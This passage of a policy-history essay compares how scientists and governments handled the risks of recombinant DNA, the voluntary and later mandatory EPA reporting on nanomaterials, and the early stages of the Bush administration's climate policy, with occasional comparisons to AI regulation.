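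Their tactics had changed more than their aim, which was one set of rules written largely by scientists. They had seen a federal law as protection while Cambridge threatened to ban their work, but then came to see Kennedy's commission as the bigger threat. Some of their tactics were plainly meant to delay the bill. A university lobbyist told Fields that opponents hoped the Senate would leave it alone "so it can fester awhile".

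Universities had money at stake as well as academic freedom. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, Fornell (1977), of the University of Minnesota's patent office, told HEW's chief patent lawyer that HEW seemed a better monitor than Kennedy's commission. The lawyer had been sending him news of the bills. The letter shows that universities were already following the bills with inventions in mind, though one patent officer's opinion doesn't establish that patents drove the scientists' campaign.

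Harvard lobbied for a law, provided that it overrode local rules. It formed a group called Friends of DNA with two other universities, and the group hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* that Staggers asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Congressional staff said the draft contained procedural errors, and Rogers wrote another.

Drug companies played a smaller part. They wanted to protect trade secrets and avoid conflicting rules. NIH consulted them before it issued the guidelines, and its officials met them again in 1978 to discuss the planned revision. But scientific societies and universities supplied most of the public opposition to Kennedy's bill, so this was not a case of industry blocking a regulator.

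### How the bills failed

Kennedy put off action in September 1977. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that in the House, animosity between the chairmen of the committee and its subcommittee helped sink the legislation. The two chairmen, Staggers and Rogers, nevertheless sponsored the interim bill together the following year.

Zimmerman gave a more mundane explanation for the failures of 1977. He said the bills contained so much administrative detail that members kept proposing amendments, and progress stopped through inertia. He also thought the most vocal scientists did not understand administrative law. He had worked on the legislation as a staff member, so he had reason to blame its critics, but his account helps explain why the milder House bill also stalled.

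The 1978 bill had better prospects. Fredrickson personally called it the most promising solution yet, and by June it had cleared committee. The remaining dispute was over preemption, or whether the federal law would override local rules. Harvard insisted on preemption, environmental groups opposed it, and Kennedy continued to defend local governments. Aides told Chira that the Senate would probably not pass a bill without some form of preemption.

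Kennedy and another senator, Adlai Stevenson III, asked HEW in May 1978 to consider imposing the guidelines on everyone without a new law. The secretary might have done so under a section of the Public Health Service Act that allowed him to make rules against the spread of communicable disease. HEW's lawyers advised that he could be exceeding his authority, since nobody had shown that the research spread disease. The Congress ended that autumn without passing a law.

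### What the science showed, and when

In June 1977, while the bills were still pending, NIH held a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the main fear, that inserting foreign DNA could turn K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into the cause of an epidemic. Many of the experts there specialized in infectious disease. The strain came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s and had spent decades in laboratories. To cause an epidemic, it would have had to survive in the gut, keep the foreign gene, make its host ill and then spread to other people.

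The participants reviewed existing and new evidence on each step and concluded that K-12 could not become an epidemic germ in this way. The Falmouth meeting came early enough to influence Congress. By October, one of the scientists behind the 1974 letter was citing the experts' virtually unanimous agreement as a reason for changing his assessment of the risk. The participants' papers appeared the next year in a journal issue, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*.

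Some of this evidence had already been presented at Asilomar, where two British bacteriologists described experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson later admitted that the guidelines should have drawn on advice from more experts on infection. Opinion therefore changed in 1977 partly because different people took part in the discussion, which is a legitimate reason, though a less dramatic one than a discovery.

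The conclusion was also narrow: it covered only epidemics caused by one weakened strain. It did not settle whether a laboratory worker might fall ill, whether a gene might move into a hardier bacterium, or whether other host organisms were safe. In 1979 a scientist who opposed a broad exemption for K-12 experiments complained to Fredrickson that many of the questions raised at Falmouth remained open.

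Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH ran a more direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and infects mice easily, so that even a rare escape from the bacteria should be detectable. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers spliced polyoma DNA into plasmids or bacterial viruses and put these into K-12.
2. They fed or injected mice with the altered bacteria, and in other tests with the recombinant DNA or bacterial viruses alone.
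3. They checked whether the mice developed polyoma infections, and compared the results with those from the ordinary virus.

Mice that received live bacteria carrying the plasmids did not become infected, a result that supporters of the research emphasised. Some forms of the recombinant material caused infection when the researchers injected them directly, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Critics cited those infections as proof that a spliced virus could still be infectious.

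An opponent of the research sued in May 1977 to block this study, and a judge did not refuse the injunction until March 1978. The results appeared in 1979, after the bills had failed, so they may have justified the decision not to pass a law but cannot explain why senators lost interest in 1977. Strict rules also made the risk harder to measure, because some of the most informative experiments needed the scarcest laboratories. The Staggers and Rogers bill would have addressed this by letting the secretary exempt approved studies of risk.

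### The rules relax

NIH's revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and returned more responsibility to universities. They also included a procedure for further changes, which the 1976 version had lacked. HEW put more members of the public on the advisory committee and had the secretary, rather than the NIH director, appoint them.

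Some critics saw the revision as a manoeuvre against Congress. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said Fredrickson had told a meeting that he wanted the changes approved before a law took effect. An NIH spokesman denied any political motive and said the proposals predated the current bills. The dates support the spokesman, because the advisory committee began its revision in January 1977, a month before the first of the year's bills. NIH may still have tried to finish quickly, as King's account suggests if it is accurate, but the revision took two years.

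That delay weakens one of the main arguments for guidelines. Fredrickson had avoided formal regulations partly so that the rules could keep up with new information, yet he describes the guidelines as practically frozen for two and a half years. The Staggers and Rogers bill would have let the HEW secretary exempt safe experiments by a simple order. A statute is not necessarily slower to change than a guideline if its drafters plan for revision.

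In 1980 and 1981 some Asilomar organisers supported proposals to abolish the advisory committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, a former congressman, kept it but relaxed the rules further. By about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

### Companies submit voluntarily

When HEW released the revised guidelines, its secretary, Joseph Califano, asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research. Until those agencies developed their own expertise, the NIH committee filled in for them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, describes the arrangement in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. From 1980, companies including Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the committee their plans, and it wrote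 safety advice for large-scale production.

The companies had reasons to cooperate. They would need FDA approval to sell a drug, and a firm that had ignored the accepted precautions would have been harder to defend in court after an accident. But the arrangement was awkward for a committee that had made a point of meeting in public. Companies wanted to keep their methods secret, so the committee had to decide when to close its meetings. Fredrickson had already conceded that NIH had limited ability to protect commercial data. A company that disliked the committee's advice could also have stopped asking for it.

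The harder problem came when companies and universities wanted to release altered organisms outdoors. After a 1983 hearing chaired by Representative Al Gore, congressional staff found that federal agencies lacked the expertise to evaluate such releases. The staff also urged the NIH committee to stop reviewing private projects under its voluntary policy.

The White House responded in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It created no new agency or statute and divided biotechnology products among existing regulators. It assigned drugs and food to the FDA, pesticides and certain microbes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and plants and animals to the Department of Agriculture. The officials behind it reasoned that risk came from a product's characteristics and use, and that gene splicing was not dangerous in itself. White House officials made a similar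 argument about AI thirty years later.

The framework imposed binding duties on companies, which the NIH guidelines had never done. A genetically engineered drug, for example, needed FDA approval like any other drug. But the framework left gaps between the agencies, and by 1990, according to Fredrickson, the EPA was refusing to attend the coordinating committee until it was reformed. The framework also dealt mainly with products and releases into the environment. An experiment that stayed inside a private laboratory, the kind that had frightened people in 1974, could still fall outside every agency's authority.

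### The gap for private laboratories

NIH has partly closed this gap. An institution that takes NIH money for any recombinant DNA research must now apply the guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever pays. A separate federal law binds private laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens. Some towns also have their own rules. Cambridge's ordinance applied to companies as well as universities, and the city still became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology. The industry could evidently grow under a binding rule, although the earlier moratorium delayed Harvard scientists.

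A funder's control weakens as its share of the funding shrinks. Walters cites NIH figures showing that between 1986 and 1995 federal spending on health research roughly doubled, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry's tripled, from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. Guidelines that covered most of the field in 1976 would have covered less than half of it twenty years later if they had relied on grants alone.

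A government can lose influence over research when it stops funding it altogether, as happened with research on human fertility. Federal funding for studies of in vitro fertilisation needed the approval of a board, which the government let lapse in 1980. The studies continued in private clinics. Cook-Deegan quotes a 1988 finding by Congress's technology office that the funding moratorium had removed "the most direct line of authority" the government had over the field.

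President Trump returned to the problem in May 2025 with an executive order on the safety of biological research. It restricted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. It also gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy to govern, limit and track such research done without federal money. The order called for legislative proposals wherever the government lacked the necessary authority, nearly half a century after the agencies' committee had concluded that only a new law could reach every laboratory.

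### Prudent self-restraint or a narrowed question

Berg and many of his colleagues regarded the episode as a success. They took precautions while they knew little about the risks and relaxed them as evidence accumulated, and no known disaster followed. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, Berg said in a March 1977 interview, when Congress was threatening to regulate his field, that raising the alarm had been right at the time. Walters agrees, and estimates that Asilomar and the advisory committee delayed the research by two or three years at most.

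Walters also considers whether a funder was the right overseer. He thinks the arrangement worked because most of the money was federal, the committee met in public, and Fredrickson gave it independence. Although he admired the system and helped to run it, he sees good theoretical arguments for separating oversight from funding in the future.

The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the hazard was never real, any policy would have had the same result, including none. Fredrickson argued against judging Asilomar by what people learned later, because the participants had to act on what they knew in 1975. By that standard the pause was sensible, but the standard applies equally to the bills of 1977, whose sponsors faced a risk that nobody had yet measured.

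Susan Wright, a historian of science, and Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge citizens' board, are more critical, arguing that scientists narrowed a broad public question to a technical one about laboratory safety. Wright's book *Molecular Politics* places the Falmouth meeting in a chapter on "the politics of risk assessment" and follows it with one called "Derailing Legislation". Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* made a related complaint during the debate. It called the eventual uses of the technology probably the gravest threat, and warned that genetic explanations of social problems could justify cutting social services or suppressing dissent.

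Their criticism is compatible with much of what Berg believed. Scientists could test whether K-12 survived in the gut, and the results were a good reason to relax a rule about K-12, but experiments could not settle who should profit from altered organisms or whether a funding agency should oversee a field it was promoting. Once the feared epidemic seemed implausible, Congress lost its most urgent reason to act, and critics lost their best chance to have those other questions considered.

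The critics' case is weaker if it implies that a law would have settled these questions, because most of the 1977 proposals also concentrated on safety. Zimmerman wrote that their sponsors never intended to replace the technical standards in the NIH guidelines. Kennedy's commission would have had a non-biologist majority, but its main job would still have been to license laboratories. The clearest loss from not having a law was the legal power to inspect private laboratories. Britain showed that a country could have such a power and keep its scientists. By 1990, a committee there was advising a health and safety regulator that had statutory authority over the work.

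## Nanotechnology: safety research and voluntary reporting before rules

In June 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held a public meeting about asking companies to voluntarily report what they knew about the nanomaterials they made. A rule requiring them to report this information took effect in August 2017. Research funding increased much sooner. Federal spending on studies of nanotechnology's risks grew about tenfold between 2004 and 2010, according to official figures.

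Companies and environmental groups lobbied for safety research funding, often in the same letters. Several of the environmental groups were also pressing for regulation, so the request for research was not industry's substitute for their demand for rules.

### Why size can change toxicity

Engineered nanomaterials are substances deliberately made with features between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide). They include carbon nanotubes, which are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into cylinders, and very fine grains of familiar substances such as silver or titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in sunscreen. Manufacturers want them because their properties change at this scale. *Nanotechnology* (2008), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that copper becomes transparent and gold, normally inert, becomes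 a chemical catalyst.

A sphere of diameter *d* has a surface area of 6/*d* per unit of volume, so a gram of grains 10 nanometres across has a thousand times as much surface as a gram of the same material in grains 10 micrometres across. Chemical reactions take place at the surface, so a dose that is tiny by weight may have large effects. Shape also matters. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, compared a skillet with a kitchen knife, which are both mostly iron but can hurt people in very different ways.

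Small particles can also reach places that larger ones cannot. In *Getting Nanotechnology Right the First Time*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the campaign group Environmental Defense (now the Environmental Defense Fund) reviewed the early experiments. Some inhaled particles had travelled from the nose along nerves into the brain. Buckyballs, which are hollow carbon molecules, had damaged brain cells in fish, and carbon nanotubes placed in the lungs of rats and mice had caused unusual lesions within 30 days.

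These results were a reason for concern but a poor basis for a safety limit. Environmental Defense acknowledged that the doses and methods might not match what people would encounter. Other scientists suspected that impurities from manufacturing had caused some of the damage. Researchers at Rice University found that altering the surface of nanotubes could make them less toxic to cells.

The main US law on industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), was poorly suited to nanomaterials. It requires a company to notify the EPA before selling a new chemical, but it defines a chemical by its molecules. Titanium dioxide has the same molecules at any size, so a company could start selling it in nanoscale form without giving notice. The EPA confirmed this reading in January 2008, although Environmental Defense had urged it to treat nanomaterials as new chemicals unless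 they were shown to lack novel properties.

Carbon nanotubes did count as new chemicals. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), officials had reviewed more than fifty notices for new nanoscale chemicals since January 2005. They limited uses, required gloves and respirators, or ordered tests where they thought it necessary. The United States therefore had binding oversight of some nanomaterials from early on, but there was a gap for existing chemicals made in nanoscale sizes.

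### Calls for a moratorium and for a new law

The earliest and most drastic demand came in 2002, when the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, asked heads of state to declare "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials" and start a global evaluation of the technology. The policy analyst J. Clarence Davies wrote in *Managing the Effects of Nanotechnology* that he knew of no other organisation that had called for a ban. In May 2006 Friends of the Earth asked for a narrower moratorium on new sunscreens, cosmetics and personal care products until scientists had completed safety studies and governments had adequate regulations.

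In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a more moderate report in 2004. They recommended avoiding the release of manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes into the environment as far as possible until more was known about the effects. They also wanted to prohibit the use of loose nanoparticles to clean up polluted land or water until researchers understood the risks and benefits.

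All of these proposals called for restrictions first, to be lifted if research justified it, much as Paul Berg's committee had done with recombinant DNA. Under a moratorium, companies lose sales when research is slow, so they have a reason to help speed it up.

Davies set out the most detailed plan for a US law in 2006. He was a senior adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a policy group at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, and had written the original version of TSCA as a government official in the 1970s. His law would have worked in four stages:

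1. The EPA would define which products the law covered and what tests they needed. Davies thought it might have to exempt up to 80 or 90 per cent of nanotechnology products to keep the work manageable.
2. Before selling a product, its maker would submit a "sustainability plan" with test results, an analysis of the product's whole life cycle, any proposed labels or restrictions, and an explanation of why the remaining risk was acceptable.
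3. The EPA would approve the plan, change it or reject it.
4. After approval, the maker would report any evidence of harm, and the EPA could require more tests.

Under Davies's proposal, the maker would have to show that its product did not pose an unacceptable risk. Davies pointed out that two small changes would make the proposal much like TSCA. The government would have to prove the risk, and the company could go ahead if officials did not act within, say, 90 days. The burden of proof would have mattered more than most of the law's details, because whoever must supply the proof usually loses when nobody has much evidence.

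Davies said he was writing to inform readers, not to persuade them, although his research had convinced him that the country needed a new law. He thought passing one was "close to impossible" in the political climate of the time. Under his plan, the EPA might not have had enough staff to review the data it received. The agency had seldom demanded test data under TSCA, partly because it lacked the staff to review them.

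### What companies and campaigners asked for together

On 14 June 2005 the heads of Environmental Defense and the chemical company DuPont published a joint appeal, *Let's Get Nanotech Right*, in the *Wall Street Journal* (Krupp and Holliday, 2005). Their three main requests were that businesses test new nanoproducts before selling them, that the government raise the share of its nanotechnology budget that went to health and environmental risks from 4 per cent to about 10 per cent, and that officials reassess regulations written before nanotechnology existed and change them where necessary.

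This was a call for regulation as well as research, but it gave a percentage for the research and named no agency, power or deadline for the rules. The US Senate's 2024 AI plan was also more specific about research than about rules. Still, Holliday had publicly accepted that companies should test their products before sale, which went beyond a request for research.

On 14 February 2006, 15 companies and non-profit organisations wrote to members of the congressional committees that decide federal spending. DuPont and Environmental Defense led the group, according to *Team of 15 companies and NGOs call for nanosafety funding* (Christine, 2006), an announcement from one of the signatories. Other signatories included the chemical company BASF, the trade association NanoBusiness Alliance and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The group asked for a significant increase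 in research on health and environmental effects and did not mention regulation. It argued that federal research should supply the basic methods and tools that companies could then use to examine their own products.

The letter probably focused on research funding because it was addressed to a spending committee, which can increase a research budget but does not normally write chemical law. It does not seem to have been a retreat from the article of eight months before, since the campaigners kept up their other demands. The Natural Resources Defense Council had joined Greenpeace and others in June 2005 in asking the EPA to regulate nanomaterials under TSCA. Environmental Defense wanted at least $100 million a year for risk research, tighter use of TSCA, and corporate standards of care until new rules arrived.

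The companies had commercial reasons to want the research. Public hostility to genetically modified crops had recently closed export markets, and Environmental Defense warned that nanotechnology could suffer a similar backlash. Krupp and Holliday also expected regulation to create "a level playing field for business", which would help careful firms compete with careless ones. DuPont did some of the work itself. In June 2007, it and Environmental Defense published a voluntary six-step procedure that any company could use to assess a nanomaterial.

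The coalition's later requests were about planning. In a letter published by the Environmental Defense Fund, it asked senators to pay for a "roadmap" for federal safety research. Congress included a measure on the roadmap in its spending act for 2008, which the coalition welcomed in *Stakeholders Applaud Measure in FY 2008 Appropriations Act* (Environmental Defense Fund, 2008). That December, companies and campaigners said in a joint statement, *National Research Council* (Environmental Defense Fund), that they had been urging the government for three years to pay more attention to the risks.

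### How much of the safety money was for safety

The large sums had come earlier, with the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised about $3.68 billion over four years for five agencies. The EPA's share was $24.8 million, or less than 0.7 per cent. Congress wanted researchers to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possibility that nanotechnology would help produce AI that "exceeds human capacity". The act also required a study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, but it didn't require anyone to adopt them, and it set aside no specific sum for safety testing.

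No one controlled the safety budget as a whole. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates the work of federal agencies, had no money of its own and could not tell them what to study. It added up the spending they reported. For 2006, they reported $37.7 million for research on environmental, health and safety risks, about 3 per cent of federal spending on nanotechnology research.

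Andrew Maynard, the chief science adviser at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, told Congress in April 2008 that the government had spent only about $13 million in 2006 on research highly relevant to risk. His figure came from a list of projects that the NNI had published in 2008 and valued at about five times that amount. The official total came from a different, shorter list, so the gap between the two figures does not show that two-thirds of the official total was false.

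| Who counted | What they included | Total for 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| NNI, budget figure | Projects whose primary purpose was to study risk | $37.7 million |
| GAO | The same projects, without those it judged to be about something else | About $30 million |
| NNI, wider count | Projects in five fields related to risk, including measuring instruments | About $67 million |
| Maynard | Highly relevant projects on the NNI's wider list | $12.8 million |
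| Maynard | Highly or substantially relevant projects on that list | $28.9 million |
| Maynard | Highly relevant projects in his group's own, larger inventory | $20.4 million |

GAO did the closest check of the $37.7 million figure. Its auditors read the descriptions of 119 projects and found that 22, worth about $7 million, were not mainly about risk. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. The auditors blamed poor reporting categories and guidance, and did not accuse the agencies of padding the total. They also found some relevant research that the official figure had left out.

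Maynard sorted projects on the wider list by reading their published abstracts. He put a $1.1 million defence project on how the physical properties of nanomaterials affect their toxicity in the top group. He rated a $3.9 million cancer research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard lower, as having "some relevance". Cancer research of this kind is unlikely to establish how much nanotube dust a factory worker can safely breathe. NNI officials could reasonably argue, though, that scientists who design a cancer drug learn a lot about how particles move through the body, and that nobody can neatly separate this from safety research.

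His own categories required judgement too, since the top group included a $948,000 programme on asthma in the border region. The choice of list also affected his comparison with Europe, where he estimated governments had spent $23.6 million on highly relevant research. That was nearly double the $12.8 million he found on the NNI's list but slightly more than the $20.4 million in his group's inventory.

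The lobbying for more money largely worked. Official spending on risk research rose from $8.5 million in 2004 to about $90 million in 2010, although GAO could not confirm that 18 per cent of the 2010 projects it reviewed were primarily about risk. The 2010 total was close to the $100 million Environmental Defense had sought, but it was about 5 per cent of federal nanotechnology research, half the share Krupp and Holliday had requested. The president's science advisers had opposed a fixed percentage because they doubted that a very rapid increase in spending would produce equally good research.

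Maynard worried more about who chose the projects. He wanted at least $50 million a year for questions that regulators and companies urgently needed answered, overseen by a coordinator who could direct funds across agencies. The head of the NNI's coordination office objected that no single office could match the expertise of the 20 or so agencies involved. Without a coordinator, each agency kept funding research that suited its own mission, and no one was responsible for getting the EPA the answers it needed to write a rule.

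### The EPA asks for volunteers

The EPA took more than two and a half years to set up its voluntary programme. It consulted an advisory committee, held further public and expert meetings, and launched the programme on 28 January 2008 with a Federal Register notice, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008).

Companies could take part at two levels. In the Basic Program, they would have six months to send the EPA the information they already had on a material's physical and chemical properties, hazards, uses and possible human exposure, and on how they managed its risks. In the In-Depth Program, they would work with the EPA on a plan to produce new test data and would sponsor some of the tests. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at more than 30 meetings.

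By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had submitted information on 123 materials to the Basic Program. Four companies had agreed to join the In-Depth Program, all for carbon nanotubes or another carbon nanoparticle. None of the four had signed the 2006 letter asking Congress for safety research, although one, Unidym, had since merged with a signatory. The larger signatories may have been testing their materials privately, and the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, told the EPA it was interested in a joint research programme. Still, the companies had shown more interest in public research than in testing their own products with a regulator.

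EPA officials called the programme successful in their interim report of January 2009, but they also listed what was missing:

- About 90 per cent of the different nanomaterials that companies were probably selling did not appear in the submissions.
- Very few submissions contained studies of toxicity or of what happened to a material in the environment.
- Many companies claimed that some of their information was confidential, which limited what the EPA could publish.
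- The low number of In-Depth participants suggested that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

The 90 per cent figure is rough. Nobody had a complete list of nanomaterials on the market, so officials compared the submissions with a commercial database and with the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' inventory of consumer products. Both relied on sellers' claims, and some of the materials came from foreign firms that may never have sold them in the United States. A coarser comparison, by chemical, also suggests that most went unreported. Companies seemed to be selling nanoscale forms of about 91 existing chemicals. The submissions covered 28, and for 13 of those they described only research materials.

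The Environmental Defense Fund, DuPont's partner in the funding appeals, used the same figures in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) to argue that the voluntary approach had failed. A British scheme that opened in September 2006 had fared no better, receiving only 11 submissions by late 2008, two of them from universities.

Davies had predicted the problem in 2006. He wrote that a voluntary programme tends to miss "small firms making risky products and large firms with small consciences". Those are the companies a regulator most needs to hear from. He recalled an earlier EPA programme in which many companies volunteered to cut toxic air emissions. It succeeded partly because they expected the Clean Air Act to force the same cuts within a few years. Biotechnology companies that sent their plans to the NIH committee in the 1980s likewise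 knew they would need government approval to sell a drug. Many nanomaterial makers faced no such prospect, so they lost very little by ignoring the EPA's invitation.

The programme also had no specified level of participation or information quality below which the EPA would make reporting compulsory, although the advisory committee had suggested judging it by those two measures. When the results came in, the agency promised only to "consider" using its powers to require reports and tests.

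### The route to the 2017 rule

The EPA proposed a compulsory reporting rule on 6 April 2015, more than six years after the interim report. In the meantime, GAO had told Congress in *Nanotechnology* (2010) that companies were using nanomaterials widely while the EPA struggled to regulate the risks. The EPA held a public meeting on its proposal, extended the comment period and published the final rule on 12 January 2017, eight days before President Obama left office. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) calls it the first federal environmental regulation to impose reporting requirements specifically for nanoscale materials, and notes that the White House budget office also reviewed it. Under President Trump, the EPA then delayed the rule's start from May to August, as it announced in *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed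 as Nanoscale Materials* (2017).

The rule covers solids with particles between 1 and 100 nanometres that a company makes at that size to get properties the larger form lacks. Companies must report once on each covered material, describing its chemical identity, the amount they make, how they make and use it, how people or the environment might be exposed to it, and any health and safety information they have or can reasonably obtain. A company that develops a distinctly new form must report before producing it.

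EPA (2017) stated that the rule does not assume nanomaterials are harmful. Companies do not have to run tests, and the agency does not publish an inventory of nanomaterials from the reports, though it makes the non-confidential information available. The rule exempts small manufacturers and does not apply to food, drugs, pesticides or cosmetics, which other laws cover. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost industry about $27.8 million in the first year and $3.1 million a year after that.

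| Question | Davies's proposed law, 2006 | Stewardship programme, 2008 | Reporting rule, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Makers of new nanotechnology products, unless exempt | Nobody | Companies that make or process covered materials, except small ones |
| Who decides? | The EPA | Each company chooses what to report | The EPA |
| Can they stop anyone? | Yes, by rejecting a company's plan | No | Not under this rule, though the EPA has other powers under TSCA |
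| What is the trigger? | A plan to sell a new product | None | Making or processing a covered material |
| Who controls the research money? | Makers pay for the tests that the EPA requires | Companies that choose to sponsor tests | The rule requires no research |

The 2017 rule requires companies to report much the same information that the EPA had asked them to volunteer in 2008. The rule was a process rule in Casper and colleagues' sense, so gaps in toxicology do little to explain why it took until 2017.

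### Europe's earlier duties

European governments required more, and in some fields sooner. Since 2013, the European Union's 2009 cosmetics law has required companies to print "nano" after the name of any nanoscale ingredient and, for many such ingredients, to send the European Commission safety information six months before the product goes on sale. The Commission can then refer the ingredient to its scientific advisers and restrict it. The EPA's rule does not cover cosmetics, and Davies had complained that no US agency reviewed cosmetic ingredients before sale.

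France also introduced a national register in 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form must declare it annually, with its quantity and uses. If a study later suggests that a material is dangerous, officials can find out which companies handle it, though the register gives them no new power to ban anything. They get new figures every year, whereas the American rule requires one report on each form of a material.

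The record is less impressive for industrial chemicals in general. In 2008 the European Commission decided that its main chemicals law, REACH, already covered nanomaterials, and said it would consider whether they needed specific rules. Detailed requirements for nanoscale forms did not apply until January 2020, more than two years after the American rule took effect. The European requirements are much more demanding than the American rule, because companies must supply safety data to register a substance. But registration is required only from one tonne a year per company, and weight is a poor guide to the hazard of very small particles.

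### Whether the delay did harm

Later experiments have supported some of the early fears and weakened others. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh that included Maynard injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. The abdominal lining is similar to the one around the lungs, where asbestos can cause cancer. Long, straight nanotubes produced inflammation and lesions like those from long asbestos fibres, but short or tangled ones did not. The experiment was too brief to show whether the mice would develop cancer, and it did not test whether inhaled nanotubes would reach the lining around the lungs.

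In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one rigid type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of animal studies. It judged the evidence on other carbon nanotubes too limited to classify them. The danger therefore depends on a material's length, stiffness and surface, and "nanomaterial" is too broad a category for a single safety rule.

These findings count against the ETC Group's general moratorium, which would have stopped production of harmless materials along with dangerous ones. They are more favorable to Davies's proposal, which would have regulated each product based on its own test results. But in 2006 scientists had not agreed on how to test many nanomaterials, so a strict version of his law might have become a moratorium in practice, or pushed companies into expensive tests that gave the EPA little useful information.

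Nobody has documented widespread disease from engineered nanomaterials, and EPA officials said in 2009 that they had found nothing in the voluntary submissions that required them to act against an unreasonable risk. Neither fact is very reassuring, because few of the submissions contained any toxicity data and cancers caused by asbestos usually appear decades after exposure. If some nanotubes act in the same way, doctors will need to know who worked with them in the 2000s, but the United States was not systematically collecting even the manufacturers' names at the time.

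The wait saved companies the cost of reporting, but it is hard to argue that it saved them from a needless rule. The EPA eventually imposed the requirement anyway, and it had already designed a form to collect much of the same information when it launched the voluntary programme in January 2008.

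## Climate: a promise to limit carbon dioxide became a research and technology programme

On 29 September 2000 George W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to make American power plants cut their emissions of carbon dioxide, the main gas behind global warming. He withdrew the promise on 13 March 2001, less than two months after taking office. In June he announced a climate research programme and a programme to develop cleaner technology. Bush replaced the promised rule with research, whereas the campaigners who wanted rules for nanomaterials kept asking for them while safety research grew.

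### Research as the first response

In 1980 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for a thorough study of carbon dioxide and climate. A committee chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg published its report, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983. The committee expected considerable warming but saw no case yet for moving away from fossil fuels, and it recommended research and monitoring. The EPA had released a gloomier forecast a few days earlier, which President Reagan's science adviser called alarmist.

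Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg had played down a problem the physical scientists considered serious, by building the summary around the views of economists who expected people to adapt or move. Nierenberg's son Nicolas, writing with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel, replied in 2010 that the summary reflected the whole committee's view. The son had a personal stake, but it is a fair point that respected climate scientists on the committee signed the report. The committee never demanded limits, so neither account describes anyone softening such a demand.

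The Global Change Research Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed in November 1990, set up a permanent federal research programme. It required a scientific assessment for the president and Congress at least every four years, but did not oblige anyone to act on the findings.

### What Bush promised

Bush made his promise in a car parts warehouse in Saginaw, Michigan, where Salon's *Running on Reagan* (2000) reported a small crowd. He said he would "require all power plants to meet clean air standards" to reduce emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxide, mercury and carbon dioxide "within a reasonable period of time".

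Some of Bush's defenders later denied that he had promised to limit carbon dioxide. In a 2001 letter to Oil & Gas Journal, *George W. Bush CO2 policy statement*, Gerald Westbrook argued that Bush had committed himself only to clean air standards, which did not cover carbon dioxide. Westbrook thought the mention of the gas was a speechwriter's blunder. He recalled that Bush had stumbled over the words, and cited a newspaper report that Bush asked an adviser afterwards, "What was that CO2 line?"

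Others reasonably took the line as a commitment, though Bush may not have given it much thought. EHS Today's *Bush Backs Off Campaign Pledge on Pollution* quotes a campaign promise of "mandatory reduction targets" for all four pollutants, and Environmental Defense praised the plan in similar terms on the day of the speech. In March 2001 a White House aide confirmed that Christie Whitman, the new head of the EPA, had stated the administration's position when she said it wanted to regulate carbon dioxide.

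The promise grew out of Bush's experience as governor of Texas, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2003), an investigative news organisation. For two years he had backed voluntary cuts by old industrial plants that were exempt from permits. He then accepted a compromise that required power plants to cut two pollutants but left most other industries in a voluntary scheme. So few of them took part that in 2001 the legislature required permits for those plants too. The EPA later had a similar experience with nanomaterials.

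Environmental groups privately lobbied Bush for the promise to limit carbon dioxide. So did Kenneth Lay, the head of the energy company Enron and a major donor to Bush. Enron would have profited from the limit because it sold natural gas, which produces less carbon dioxide than coal for the same amount of electricity, and it hoped to trade emission permits.

### Two weeks in early 2001

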